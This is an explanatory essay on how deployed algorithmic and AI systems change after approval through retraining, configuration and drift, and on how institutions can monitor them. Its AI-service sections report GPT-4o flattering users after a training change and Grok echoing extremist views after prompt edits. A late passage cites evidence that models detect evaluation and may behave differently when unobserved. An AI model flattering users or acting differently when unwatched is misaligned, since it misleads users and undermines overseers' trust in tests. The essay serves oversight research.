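# Adaptive algorithmic systems and recalibration: how institutions can judge that a learning system needs correction

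## How a learning system's behaviour changes after it is approved

Hospitals, banks, welfare offices and courts use software to estimate, for example, how likely a patient is to deteriorate, a borrower to default or a defendant to miss a hearing. Somebody usually tests the software before it goes into use, and a regulator, committee or purchasing department approves it based on the results. It often then runs for years, during which the developer may retrain it, a technician may change a setting, or the people it assesses may come to differ from those in the test data. The approval stays on file, but it reflects only how the software performed in the original test.

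A hypothetical hospital uses a deterioration score. For each of its 10,000 admissions a month, software uses vital signs, laboratory results and nursing notes to estimate the probability that the patient will become dangerously ill. It flags every patient whose estimate is 10% or more, and a ward team goes to see them.

### Model, system and configuration

The model is the part of the system that produces the estimate. The FDA, the US agency that regulates medical devices, defines a model as a mathematical construct that turns input data into a prediction. This definition appears in its *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary*, an educational resource without legal force. A training procedure builds the model by adjusting a set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the outputs fit past cases.

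The system is everything the hospital runs, and the model may be a small part of it. In the example, the model outputs only a number between 0 and 1. The configuration is everything besides the trained model that determines what the system does. Here it includes the 10% threshold, the data feed from the laboratory, the list on the ward's screen and the rule for how quickly a nurse should respond. A configuration can also include prompts, filters, tools, routing and other human steps around the model.

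The FDA glossary defines a locked model as one that gives the same output each time it receives the same input and does not change with use, because nobody can update its "parameters or configuration". An adaptive or continually learning model has a defined process for changing its behaviour as new data come in. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, treats the two as ends of a spectrum and splits adaptation into two stages. The algorithm first learns, for instance from new cases in its training database, and is then updated when the new version goes into service. Only the update affects patients. Two people with identical readings may get different scores if one is admitted the day before the update and the other the day after.

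The algorithms that the FDA had cleared by 2019 were typically locked. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, found that health care still relied mostly on static models that people have to update from time to time. Models that keep learning in use are therefore the rarer case, in medicine at least. But a system can change even when its model is static. The 2019 paper acknowledged that people might update a locked algorithm by hand, and almost any hospital can change a threshold. The more useful concept for an institution is the adaptive system, an algorithmic system whose way of deciding can change after it goes into use, by learning or by reconfiguration. By this definition, the invented hospital has an adaptive system even if its model never learns anything again.

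Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US standards institute NIST, point out that systems that generate text are typically non-deterministic, so the same request can produce different answers at different times. A language model with frozen weights would therefore fail the glossary's test for a locked model, and a changed answer does not prove that anyone changed the system. An evaluator would have to compare many answers from before and after a suspected change.

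### Three sources of change

The model itself can change, because its developer retrains it or because it learns in use. The maintainers of QRISK, a cardiovascular risk score, now update it every year on current data and have also added predictors, according to *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*. Someone decides on each such revision, and it takes effect on a particular date, so a hospital can at least ask why and when the model changed.

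Someone can also change a part of the system outside the model. If the hypothetical hospital lowers its threshold from 10% to 8%, each patient's estimate stays the same, but the ward team gets a longer list.

Finally, the people and conditions the institution applies the system to can change. Much of this is drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, outputs or accuracy that nobody decided on. (The FDA glossary's "data drift" covers only the inputs.) *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes how patient populations change with referral patterns, health policy and treatment. In one of its examples, European fertility clinics began to transfer fewer embryos at a time and freeze more of them, which may make a model that predicts the success of treatment less accurate.

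A system can cause its own drift. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* states that putting T-MACS, a score for emergency patients, into practice changes both the mix of patients and the link between predictors and outcomes, which lowers the score's performance. In the invented hospital, if the ward team reaches flagged patients early and keeps some of them from deteriorating, fewer patients deteriorate than the score predicted, and the score looks too pessimistic.

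Some changes fit more than one category. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee runs a model that estimates patients' risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days. In its first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 that number jumped to 136. Davis and colleagues traced the jump to a decision to apply the model to a much broader set of patients; within the original group, the number stayed near 22. This configuration change left the model itself the same but brought in a new population, so on a monthly chart it looked exactly like sudden drift.

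### The layers of a deployed system

General-purpose AI systems have more parts than a hospital score, and more parties can change them. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts post-deployment changes by whether they occur in the model, the system around it or the surface that users see. Human procedure is a fourth layer, since it determines what an output leads to.

| Layer | What can change | Who can usually change it |
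|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Further training; distillation into a smaller model; quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision | The developer; a company that hosts the model, for precision; anyone with a copy, if the weights are open |
| Components around the model | System prompt (standing instructions to a language model); filters that block certain inputs or outputs; retrieval of documents; access to tools; routing of requests between models; computing budget per answer | The developer, for its own service; the host; the organisation that builds an application on the model |
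| User interface | Chatbot or programming interface; the model version behind each; a switch of model in mid-conversation | The company that runs the interface |
| Human procedure | Who sees the output, how fast they must act, what they write down | The institution that uses the system, and its staff in daily practice |

Buyers may overlook the host's effect on how a model behaves. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service applies content filtering by default that OpenAI's own programming interface does not, so the same GPT-5 model behaves differently depending on where a customer buys it. They also compared two companies that serve the same open OpenAI model. Together AI states the reduced precision at which it runs the weights, but Groq does not. Precision can affect a model's output. Changes at any of these layers can be silent updates, meaning that no public notice ties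 them to a named version and date.

No single party knows about every change that can affect a model. A hospital knows when its nurses started using a new form but may not know when the vendor adjusted a filter, and the vendor may not know about the form. Rao and colleagues cite research that describes developers, hosts and providers as each having only partial information for monitoring. The parties also differ in what they are allowed to change. A hospital is free to alter a model it built itself, but the licence for a commercial one may, as Davis and colleagues note, forbid the hospital to recalibrate or retrain it. The hospital can then find through monitoring that the model is going wrong and have no right to correct it.

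### Calibration, and a month with 260 deteriorations

When a model's scores are probabilities, the usual way to detect problems is to check its calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If the model is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 patients it scores at 10% will have the event. The FDA glossary uses "calibration" to mean adjusting a model until its probabilities match observed frequencies, while Davis and colleagues call that adjustment "recalibration" to distinguish it from the agreement itself.

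The simplest check compares totals. The invented hospital adds up its 10,000 estimates for the month, so that a patient at 10% contributes 0.1 and a patient at 1% contributes 0.01. The sum is the number of deteriorations the score predicts: 200, or 2% of admissions. One month the staff count 260. Dividing what happened by what the score predicted gives the observed-to-expected ratio:

260 ÷ 200 = 1.3

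A ratio of 1 would mean that the totals agree. A ratio of 1.3 could mean several things, and the hospital cannot tell which from the figure alone.

Calibration is different from discrimination, the ability to give higher estimates to patients who will have the event than to those who will not. Researchers usually measure discrimination with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. If a fault doubled every estimate in the hospital, the AUROC would not change because the ranking would stay the same, but every patient at 5% would move to 10% and trigger a flag.

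Van Calster and colleagues describe a comparison of two British scores for cardiovascular risk in 2 million patients. QRISK2 and a version of the older Framingham score ranked people almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776, but Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 identified 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while Framingham identified 206. A buyer who looked only at ranking would have slightly preferred Framingham, and would have sent nearly twice as many men for treatment.

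The ratio of totals can be 1 even when a score is too high for some patients and too low for others. Statisticians therefore also look at the calibration slope, which shows whether the estimates are spread too widely. The slope should be 1. If it is lower, the score is too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. A full calibration curve, which plots predicted risk against observed frequency, gives more detail but needs more data. Van Calster and colleagues mention a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without. The invented hospital barely collects that many in an ordinary month, and a smaller hospital would not.

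Calibration can slip even when nobody changes the system. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical systems in one large health organisation for 18 to 24 months, excluding any that were retrained or had their thresholds altered in that period. One was a deterioration score much like the invented one. Its calibration slope was 1.01 in the tests before release, 0.88 in the first six months of use and 0.71 after that. The AUROC, which measures ranking, fell from 0.82 to 0.81 and then to 0.78, so a hospital that tracked only ranking would have seen little wrong in the first six months. Kopanitsa found that the decline was associated much more with missing and late inputs, such as unrecorded vital signs and pending laboratory results, than with changes in the patient population. The study has a single author and a single site, and its regressions show only association,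 but it suggests that the data feed is a good first place to look.

Over longer periods the gap can become very large. EuroSCORE estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* compares its estimates with actual deaths in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average estimate was 5.6% and the actual death rate was 4.1%. By the end, the estimate had risen to 7.6% and the death rate had fallen to 2.8%, so the ratio of observed to expected deaths fell from about 0.73 to 0.37. Because the formula was fixed, its average estimate could rise only if patients' recorded risk factors worsened. Evidently they had, yet a larger share of patients survived. The formula still reflected the surgical results of an earlier period.

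Whether a ratio like that is bad news depends on what the score is used for. Vanderbilt also tracks a model that predicts readmission within 30 days. From 2018, its monthly observed-to-expected ratio fluctuated for two and a half years without a trend, then may have begun to fall in the last year of the data, up to March 2022. Davis and colleagues suggest that the hospital may have been getting better at preventing readmissions, or the model may have been losing its calibration. Managers who use the model as a fixed benchmark for quality of care want the ratio to fall, but a doctor who uses it to advise a patient needs the current estimate to be accurate.

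### Has something changed, is it wrong, and what should be done?

An institution that sees a ratio of 1.3 first has to find out whether something has changed. It needs records of every layer, some of which other companies hold, and data on outcomes, which may arrive late. In Kopanitsa's study, outcomes were available within one to three days for the deterioration score but took two to eight weeks for a diagnostic tool.

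Whether a system has changed is a separate question from whether it is wrong. EuroSCORE became badly wrong even though its formula did not change. After Vanderbilt's suicide-risk model was extended to new patients, it took seven times as many screenings to find each true case. Davis and colleagues thought this might still be a workable burden, depending on what a clinic gains from each case found.

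A correctly diagnosed problem cannot always be fixed. Davis and colleagues point to commercial clinical tools that had drifted so far in local use that they had to be taken out of service.

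## Configuration change: when settings alter decisions and the model stays the same

Suppose two benefits agencies license the same language model, with identical weights, to screen applications for emergency payments. The model estimates the probability that each application contains a false statement, and an investigator looks into any application that scores above the agency's threshold before the agency pays. The first agency prompts the model to treat a missing document as a warning sign and sets its threshold at 30%. The second agency has many applicants without a fixed address, so it prompts the model to disregard missing documents and sets its threshold at 50%.

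Both agencies then receive the same file, from an applicant who has lost her tenancy agreement. The first agency's estimate is 40%, and she waits three weeks for an investigator. The second agency's estimate is 20%, and it pays her the next day.

Changing the threshold leaves the estimate alone, as in the hospital example, but it can change the decision, so the first agency would pay if its threshold were 50%. A prompt is part of the model's input, so a new prompt can produce a new estimate from the same weights. Of the four combinations of these prompts and thresholds, only the strict prompt with the low threshold sends this applicant to an investigator. Her treatment therefore can't be predicted from the model alone or from either setting alone.

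The agencies therefore run one model but two systems. It is reasonable to treat these as one product with adjustable settings as long as the settings don't affect what the certifier vouched for. Suppose the model's certifier measured how well it ranked applications under the first agency's prompt. That result holds at any threshold, because a threshold does not change the ranking. A measured rate of false alarms holds at one threshold only. Neither result carries over to the second agency's prompt, which may change both the ranking and the estimates. A useful certificate would have to name the prompt and the threshold, or the range of each, that the certifier tested. The same problem arises when an employer reconfigures a recruitment tool it has bought, or a hospital feeds one approved system's output into another.

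### What counts as a configuration change

A configuration change occurs when someone, at a definite time, changes any part of a system other than its trained weights in a way that can alter what the system does. It differs from learning, which changes the weights, and from drift, which nobody decides on.

Under this definition, someone must decide to make the change, but its effects may be unexpected. If an engineer installs an update that contains a bug, the update is still a configuration change.

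A fault in xAI's chatbot Grok 4 shows why it helps to distinguish drift from configuration change. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the newly released model had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and picked up a viral meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". On this account, the fault came from a change in what the web contained. xAI responded by adjusting the prompts, so a log of settings would have recorded the repair but not the cause.

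A system that sets its own configuration is harder to classify. Nobody decides on each change, but it seems sensible to hold responsible the person or institution that decided to let the system make such changes. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), a book on such systems, points out that an audit must remain possible "even when the audited configuration is no longer present". For that, the system would need to save a dated copy of every configuration it adopts.

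### Grok in May and July 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok began making comments about "white genocide" in South Africa to users who had asked about unrelated subjects. According to xAI's statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone had changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time so that it would give a specific response on a political topic. xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that it had bypassed the code review for prompt edits. According to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, users noticed the fault and the company resolved it after a few hours.

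xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, to stop employees from editing them without review, and to staff a monitoring team around the clock. It did not say who had made the change, what exactly the new text was or how it had passed through. Nor was this the first time. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes.

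Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to code that fed into the bot restored discarded instructions. The company noticed the replies the next morning. Its engineers ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see which ones produced the behaviour, and identified three passages. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering, and the third asked it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Under these instructions, Grok echoed extremist views already in a thread. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot to repair it.

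In May, xAI promised safeguards that included a review of every edit to the prompt. In July, the harmful instructions came through an update to other code, so a rule that covered only direct edits to the prompt would not have caught them. No outsider has confirmed xAI's explanation of either incident, but the company did not attribute the behaviour to new training in either case.

### Six faults in Anthropic's services

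Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published two more detailed accounts. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers faults in the infrastructure that runs the models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers changes Anthropic made in March and April 2026 to its programming assistant, Claude Code, and to related products.

| Change | What users experienced | Began | Repaired |
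|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Worse answers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September; on every platform by 18 September |
| A faulty setting on servers that use one type of chip | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; obvious errors in code | 25 August 2025 | 2 September |
| New code for choosing the next word set off a hidden compiler fault | The likeliest word sometimes dropped out | Late August 2025 | 4 or 12 September, depending on the model |
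| Claude Code's default reasoning effort went from high to medium | Less intelligent answers, with less waiting | 4 March 2026 | 7 April |
| A bug in a cost-saving feature deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool | 26 March 2026 | 10 April |
| A new prompt instruction limited the length of replies | Worse code | 16 April 2026 | 20 April |

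The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread the load across servers, which sent many more short requests to the wrong machines. In the worst hour, two days later, 16% of requests were misrouted. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message misrouted. The rate was much lower for customers who bought the model through other cloud services, peaking at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

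The compiler fault was older. In December 2024 engineers found that the most likely word sometimes disappeared, and they installed a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. The removal exposed a deeper fault that the workaround had been masking. Removing an old setting is also a configuration change, and its effect can depend on a forgotten problem.

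Before release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers make spot checks, and tried changes on small groups. Anthropic says these checks missed the 2025 faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final answer may not detect the mistake. Human and automated code reviews, several layers of software tests and use by the company's own staff all missed the deletion bug of 2026. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and the engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. The length limits had also gone through several weeks of internal testing. One evaluation showed a 3% drop only later, when engineers tested the prompt line by line on a broader set of evaluations.

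The change to the default effort differs because the tests worked, showing slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Anthropic notified users of the change within the product, and anyone could switch back. Most people kept the default, many complained, and the company concluded that it had chosen the wrong trade-off. Further accuracy tests could not have settled the dispute, which was over how much quality to give up for speed.

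In both years users reported trouble before the company understood it, and at first their complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. The faults overlapped and reached different customers at different times, which made the pattern harder to see. In 2026 the programming interface that outside developers use to access the models was unaffected. An evaluator testing Opus 4.6 through that interface every day in March would have found no decline, even though programmers using the same model in Claude Code were right to complain of one.

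Configuration changes that stop a service from working are much easier to find than those that make its answers worse. On 14 July 2026, a routing change overloaded some of the servers behind ChatGPT's website, and OpenAI reversed it in about 40 minutes (OpenAI, 2026). An outage in February, which OpenAI traced to a configuration change that introduced an unexpected type of data, lasted just under three hours (OpenAI, 2026). Failed logins and error messages are easy to count, but a worse answer still arrives on time and in the usual form, so someone has to judge its quality to find the fault.

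### Where training begins

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a change in training, although from the outside the episode looked much like the Grok incidents. In the reinforcement learning OpenAI uses, a model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. For this update the company added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

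A reward is a setting of the training procedure, and it reaches users only through new weights. Although somebody chose the new reward, as somebody chooses a threshold, the update changed the model and so falls outside the definition of a configuration change. An institution can undo a bad threshold by restoring the old number, but removing a bad reward leaves the weights already trained on it unchanged until the developer retrains the model or goes back to an older copy.

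OpenAI's prepared tests and a trial with a small number of users had generally produced good results. Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the release checks included no test for flattery, and the company went ahead because of the positive results. It rolled out the model on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the damage, so its first repair for a fault in the weights was a configuration change. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

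A later episode at OpenAI crossed the same boundary more slowly. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that these mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, a setting that gave the model a playful prompt. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so they averaged nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as the rest.

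The prompt was only part of the cause, although those figures point to it. In training, a reward intended for the Nerdy personality had favoured answers that mentioned creatures. Mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in responses with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5, which never had the setting, used the words more often than GPT-5.4 had. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. OpenAI then added an instruction against goblins to the prompt of Codex, its programming tool, and published a command that let users remove it. The tendency remained in the model's weights, and the instruction affected whether users saw it.

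### People as part of the configuration

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) uses "configuration" more broadly than the technical settings discussed so far, to mean the whole arrangement of people and machines. In this sense, the same software at a different scale, in a different institution or under different supervision is a different configuration, even if nobody has changed the technology. The paper gives the example of a government that buys fraud detection from a supplier and later builds and runs an equivalent system itself. Officials who supervised the supplier must then answer for the government's own decisions, and the procedures for overseeing a contractor no longer fit.

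The paper draws a stronger claim from this, that because people design oversight for one division of work, it can stop working if that division shifts, even though neither the system nor the institution has failed. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens, but a small calculation makes the claim easier to test.

Suppose the first benefits agency also has its model draft refusals, and a reviewer checks each draft before it goes out. She receives 40 a day, the most she can read properly. One draft in ten is wrong, so she sees 4 wrong drafts a day and catches 3, and one applicant receives a wrongful refusal. Then her caseload triples to 120. She still reads 40 properly and approves the other 80 unread. The model is as accurate as before, but it now produces 12 wrong drafts a day. She still catches only 3, so 9 applicants a day receive wrongful refusals, nine times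 as many as before.

No check on the model would reveal this, because the share of wrong drafts is still one in ten. The agency's own records could even mislead it. The reviewer used to overturn 3 drafts in 40, or 7.5%, and now overturns 3 in 120, or 2.5%. A manager who saw only that percentage might think that the model had improved. (If she instead gave every file a third of the time, the result would depend on how many errors she can catch at that speed, which few agencies are likely to have measured.)

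One can fairly object that the reviewer's working conditions have broken down. If the approval had stated that one person may check at most 40 drafts a day, any supervisor could see that a load of 120 breached it. The claim by Engin and colleagues is therefore most convincing where the people who designed the oversight relied on a workload, a level of skill or a chain of responsibility that they never wrote down. The example also shows that the cause of a change can matter less than its result. Applicants fare the same whether a recession brings in more applications, which is drift, or managers dismiss two of three reviewers, which is a configuration change.

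Some evidence from software development suggests that human review fails to keep up as a project grows. *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (2026) is a case study of a project in which AI agents wrote code. Weak forms of control failed as the project and its use of agents grew. The study concludes that human review becomes a bottleneck unless the project builds its rules into its tools, for example in a type system, which automatically rejects code that mixes up different kinds of data. The study covers a single case and makes no claim about how common the pattern is. The remedy would only partly work for the benefits agency, because software can reject a draft refusal that cites no legal ground, but somebody still has to decide whether an applicant's explanation is believable.

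### If most changes are trivial

It may well be true that companies edit prompts and settings constantly and that nearly all the edits do no harm. The episodes above don't rule this out, because they come from post-mortems. Companies write those about changes that went wrong, so they don't show how many went well.

These episodes show that the size of an edit is a poor guide to the size of its effect. The length limits that Anthropic withdrew were two short sentences. A routine change to load balancing raised the share of misrouted requests from 0.8% to 16%. Conversely, Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips, a large engineering difference that is meant not to affect the quality of the answers. A rule that exempted edits from scrutiny when they altered little text or code would have let through several of the worst changes described here.

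Reassessing the system after every edit is impractical. If an agency made 20 edits a month and an independent assessment took two weeks, each month would create 40 weeks of work for the assessor. Those assessments could still miss harm because edits interact, and 20 edits make 190 possible pairs. Anthropic found that its length limits did harm in combination with other prompt changes, and OpenAI suspected the same of its separate training improvements.

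Institutions can check a configuration change without repeating the whole assessment. Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of automated evaluations, separately for each model, on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Changes that might reduce the quality of answers will also go through a waiting period and a gradual rollout. Abraham and Bucknall propose that developers log every change to a component such as a prompt, filter or routing rule, but repeat the full evaluation only when measured behaviour has shifted far enough. They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations, and they warn that a company could tune its system to the tests while its behaviour changes elsewhere.

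A benefits agency could do something similar on a small scale. It could keep a few hundred old applications, run them through the system several times after each edit, and look at every case where the decision changed. With enough applications like the one with the missing tenancy agreement, this would show how a stricter prompt or a lower threshold affects people in that position. It would not reveal the overloaded reviewer, because the system would produce the same drafts for her files as before. To detect that problem, the agency would have to count how many drafts each reviewer handles in a day and occasionally have a second person read a sample of the drafts that reviewer approved.

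## Point-in-time assessment and the assumptions it rests on

Suppose an auditor tests the hypothetical hospital's deterioration score on 1 March. The score predicts the right number of deteriorations to within 10%, the tolerance the hospital has set, and the hospital files the report. In October a doctor asks whether she can trust the score, and a manager says yes, because it passed its audit. The manager is relying on a point-in-time assessment, meaning a test, audit or certification of a system as it stood on one date. To get from a result in March to a conclusion about October, he needs four premises:

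1. The system in use is the system that the auditor tested.
2. It behaves in use as it behaved under test.
3. The conditions of use, such as the mix of patients and the quality of the data, resemble those of the test.
4. The standard that the auditor applied, here the 10% tolerance, still applies.

The audit result still holds if all four assumptions are true. If any of them is false, the score may still be accurate, but the audit no longer shows that it is, so the hospital needs new evidence to find out.

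All four premises have to be true at the same time. If each had a 90% chance of staying true for a year, and they failed independently, the chance that all four stayed true would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The 90% figure is invented, and the chances could be much better for a locked score in a stable hospital. An adaptive system is harder to vouch for because the first premise can fail whenever someone updates the system.

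### Whether the tested system is the one in use

A customer who buys access to an AI model usually knows it only by name. Abraham and Bucknall examined whether outsiders could check that the model sold under that name is the one in the company's published safety tests. In their August 2026 study, they scored nine companies that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) on 29 questions. The questions covered version names, change logs, differences between the chatbot and the programming interface, retirement of old models, safety evaluations, reproducibility and support for outside monitoring. They also scored seven hosts, which run models from several developers, on four further questions.

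One person did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary customer access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence, more than 270 entries, justified the scores, but did not rescore the companies. Where no company met a criterion, the researchers searched the documentation again for a counterexample. The zeros are therefore more reliable than small differences between companies, which might have changed with another rater. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, with Meta lowest at 8 and OpenAI highest at 23.

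In the table, a pinned version is one that a customer can request by a name that always refers to the same model. An alias is a name the company can redirect to a newer model.

| What the company does | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives its models dated or numbered version names | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a version that customers can pin | 5 |
| Permits independent benchmarking in its terms of service | 3 |
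| Publishes which dated version each alias currently refers to | 2 |
| Names a pinned version as the one it evaluated | 1, in part |
| Lets an outsider match the model in service to its evaluation | 0 |
| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 |

Most of these companies test their models and publish the results, but an outsider cannot match those results to the model that answers a given request. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives figures for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can request a dated version, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the report does not state which dated version produced the figures.

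Anthropic came closest, stating that it evaluated the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7. However, some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Those figures may be a cautious guide to risk, but they do not all describe the model that customers use. Even when a reply includes an exact version name, customers must rely on the company's word that the weights, prompt and filters match those in the evaluation.

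A model alias can stay the same while the model behind it changes. DeepSeek has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, and its public release notes record ten releases under that name in nineteen months. A developer whose program used the alias would have received a new model about every two months without changing the code, though they could have followed the changes by reading the notes.

Customers who want to run their own tests may also face a legal obstacle. Six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through broad clauses against building competing products. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models under such a clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among the concerns.

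The scores measure what companies disclose, so a company with a low score may still keep excellent records privately. A regulator with the power to demand those records could check far more than the researchers could, but a hospital or benefits agency usually lacks that power.

An exact record of the model version would still describe only part of the system. Suppose the benefits agency's system has seven components besides the model: a prompt, a threshold, an input filter, an output filter, a document search, a set of tools and a limit on computing time. If each has three possible settings, there are 3⁷, or 2,187, configurations, and an audit on a single day covers only one of them. At two weeks per assessment, testing them all would take about 84 years.

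If each setting had a separate effect, the auditor wouldn't need to test every configuration. She could start from one configuration and change one setting at a time, which takes 1 + 7 × 2 = 15 tests for seven settings with three options each. If settings interact in pairs, 18 well-chosen configurations are enough to cover every pair of options, but they could still miss a fault that needs three particular settings at once. Testing one setting at a time seems risky, because Anthropic's length limits did harm in combination with other prompt changes. There are also far more than three possible prompts.

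### Detecting changes from outside

If a company does not announce changes to a model, customers can try to detect them. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks, using thousands of queries. The versions had different names, so the comparison did not show whether a model could change under a fixed name. Newer methods are cheap enough to check the model behind a fixed name every hour.

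A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the reply. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used these numbers to monitor 189 endpoints, each of which is one model as served by one company. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities for the first token of the reply.

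The values fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model, partly because a server processes each request in a batch with other people's requests. The researchers therefore average each token's value over many requests in an earlier period and again in a later one, then take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. Suppose three tokens average −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 in the earlier period and −0.7, −1.1 and −3.3 in the later one. The differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.2. To judge whether 0.2 is large, the researchers pool all the readings, split them at random many times, and count how often the mean difference is at least 0.2. If this happens in only 3 of 1,000 splits, chance is an unlikely explanation.

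For the live endpoints, the researchers set a stricter alarm that ignored small shifts and went off only when a difference was far outside the endpoint's recent history. It went off 37 times, on 29 endpoints at seven companies. Of these suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because anyone can download the weights. None affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The researchers asked four companies about earlier alarms. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, the researchers cannot say how many of the 37 suspected changes were real or what caused them.

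In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) devised a way to detect changes to a model from its replies alone. The method does not need log probabilities, which were returned by only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models. They look for short prompts on which two tokens tie for most likely. With the service's randomness setting at its minimum, an unchanged model sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other. A very small change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

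An unchanged model can also give the same token three times running by luck. If two tokens are equally likely, the chance is 2 × (½)³, or one in four. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is one in 1,024. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, collecting three replies per prompt each day and using five prompts where they could find that many. They found lasting changes on eight endpoints. Hourly checks would have cost about 50 cents per endpoint per year.

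The explanation for one of the eight is in a public change log. On 29 January, the host Together AI began answering requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 with a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A buyer who had approved the first model would still have had that approval on file while receiving answers from the second.

Other methods compare longer texts. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) measured linguistic and psycholinguistic features of generated text and used them to distinguish five OpenAI models and one Meta model.

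An alarm from any of these methods shows only that the output has changed. New chips or new weights can set it off, and either may be harmless, so the alarm is better used to prompt a closer test than to replace one. The methods that check a single token would also miss a change that affects only later text, such as a company shortening its replies at busy times. A company could learn to recognise the monitoring requests and answer only those consistently, though it would risk its reputation.

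### When the same system gives different results

A system can behave differently in use than it did in testing, even if it has not changed. Rao and colleagues cite evidence that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently when they are not.

Point-in-time tests can miss faults because they include few cases. A model that gives harmful answers to 3 in 1,000 requests has about a 5% chance (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) of giving none in 1,000 test cases. At a million requests a day, it would give about 3,000 harmful answers daily. Tests also cover only the faults that their designers thought of, as OpenAI found when its GPT-4o update passed the prepared checks and then flattered users.

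Learning widens the gap between how a system behaves when assessed and how it behaves in use. Some tutoring programs, for example, adapt to each pupil's mistakes. An auditor who tries such a program for an afternoon sees how it treats a pupil it has little data on. By the sixth month, it may be treating a real pupil in ways that no test covered, even though its code and learning rule have not changed.

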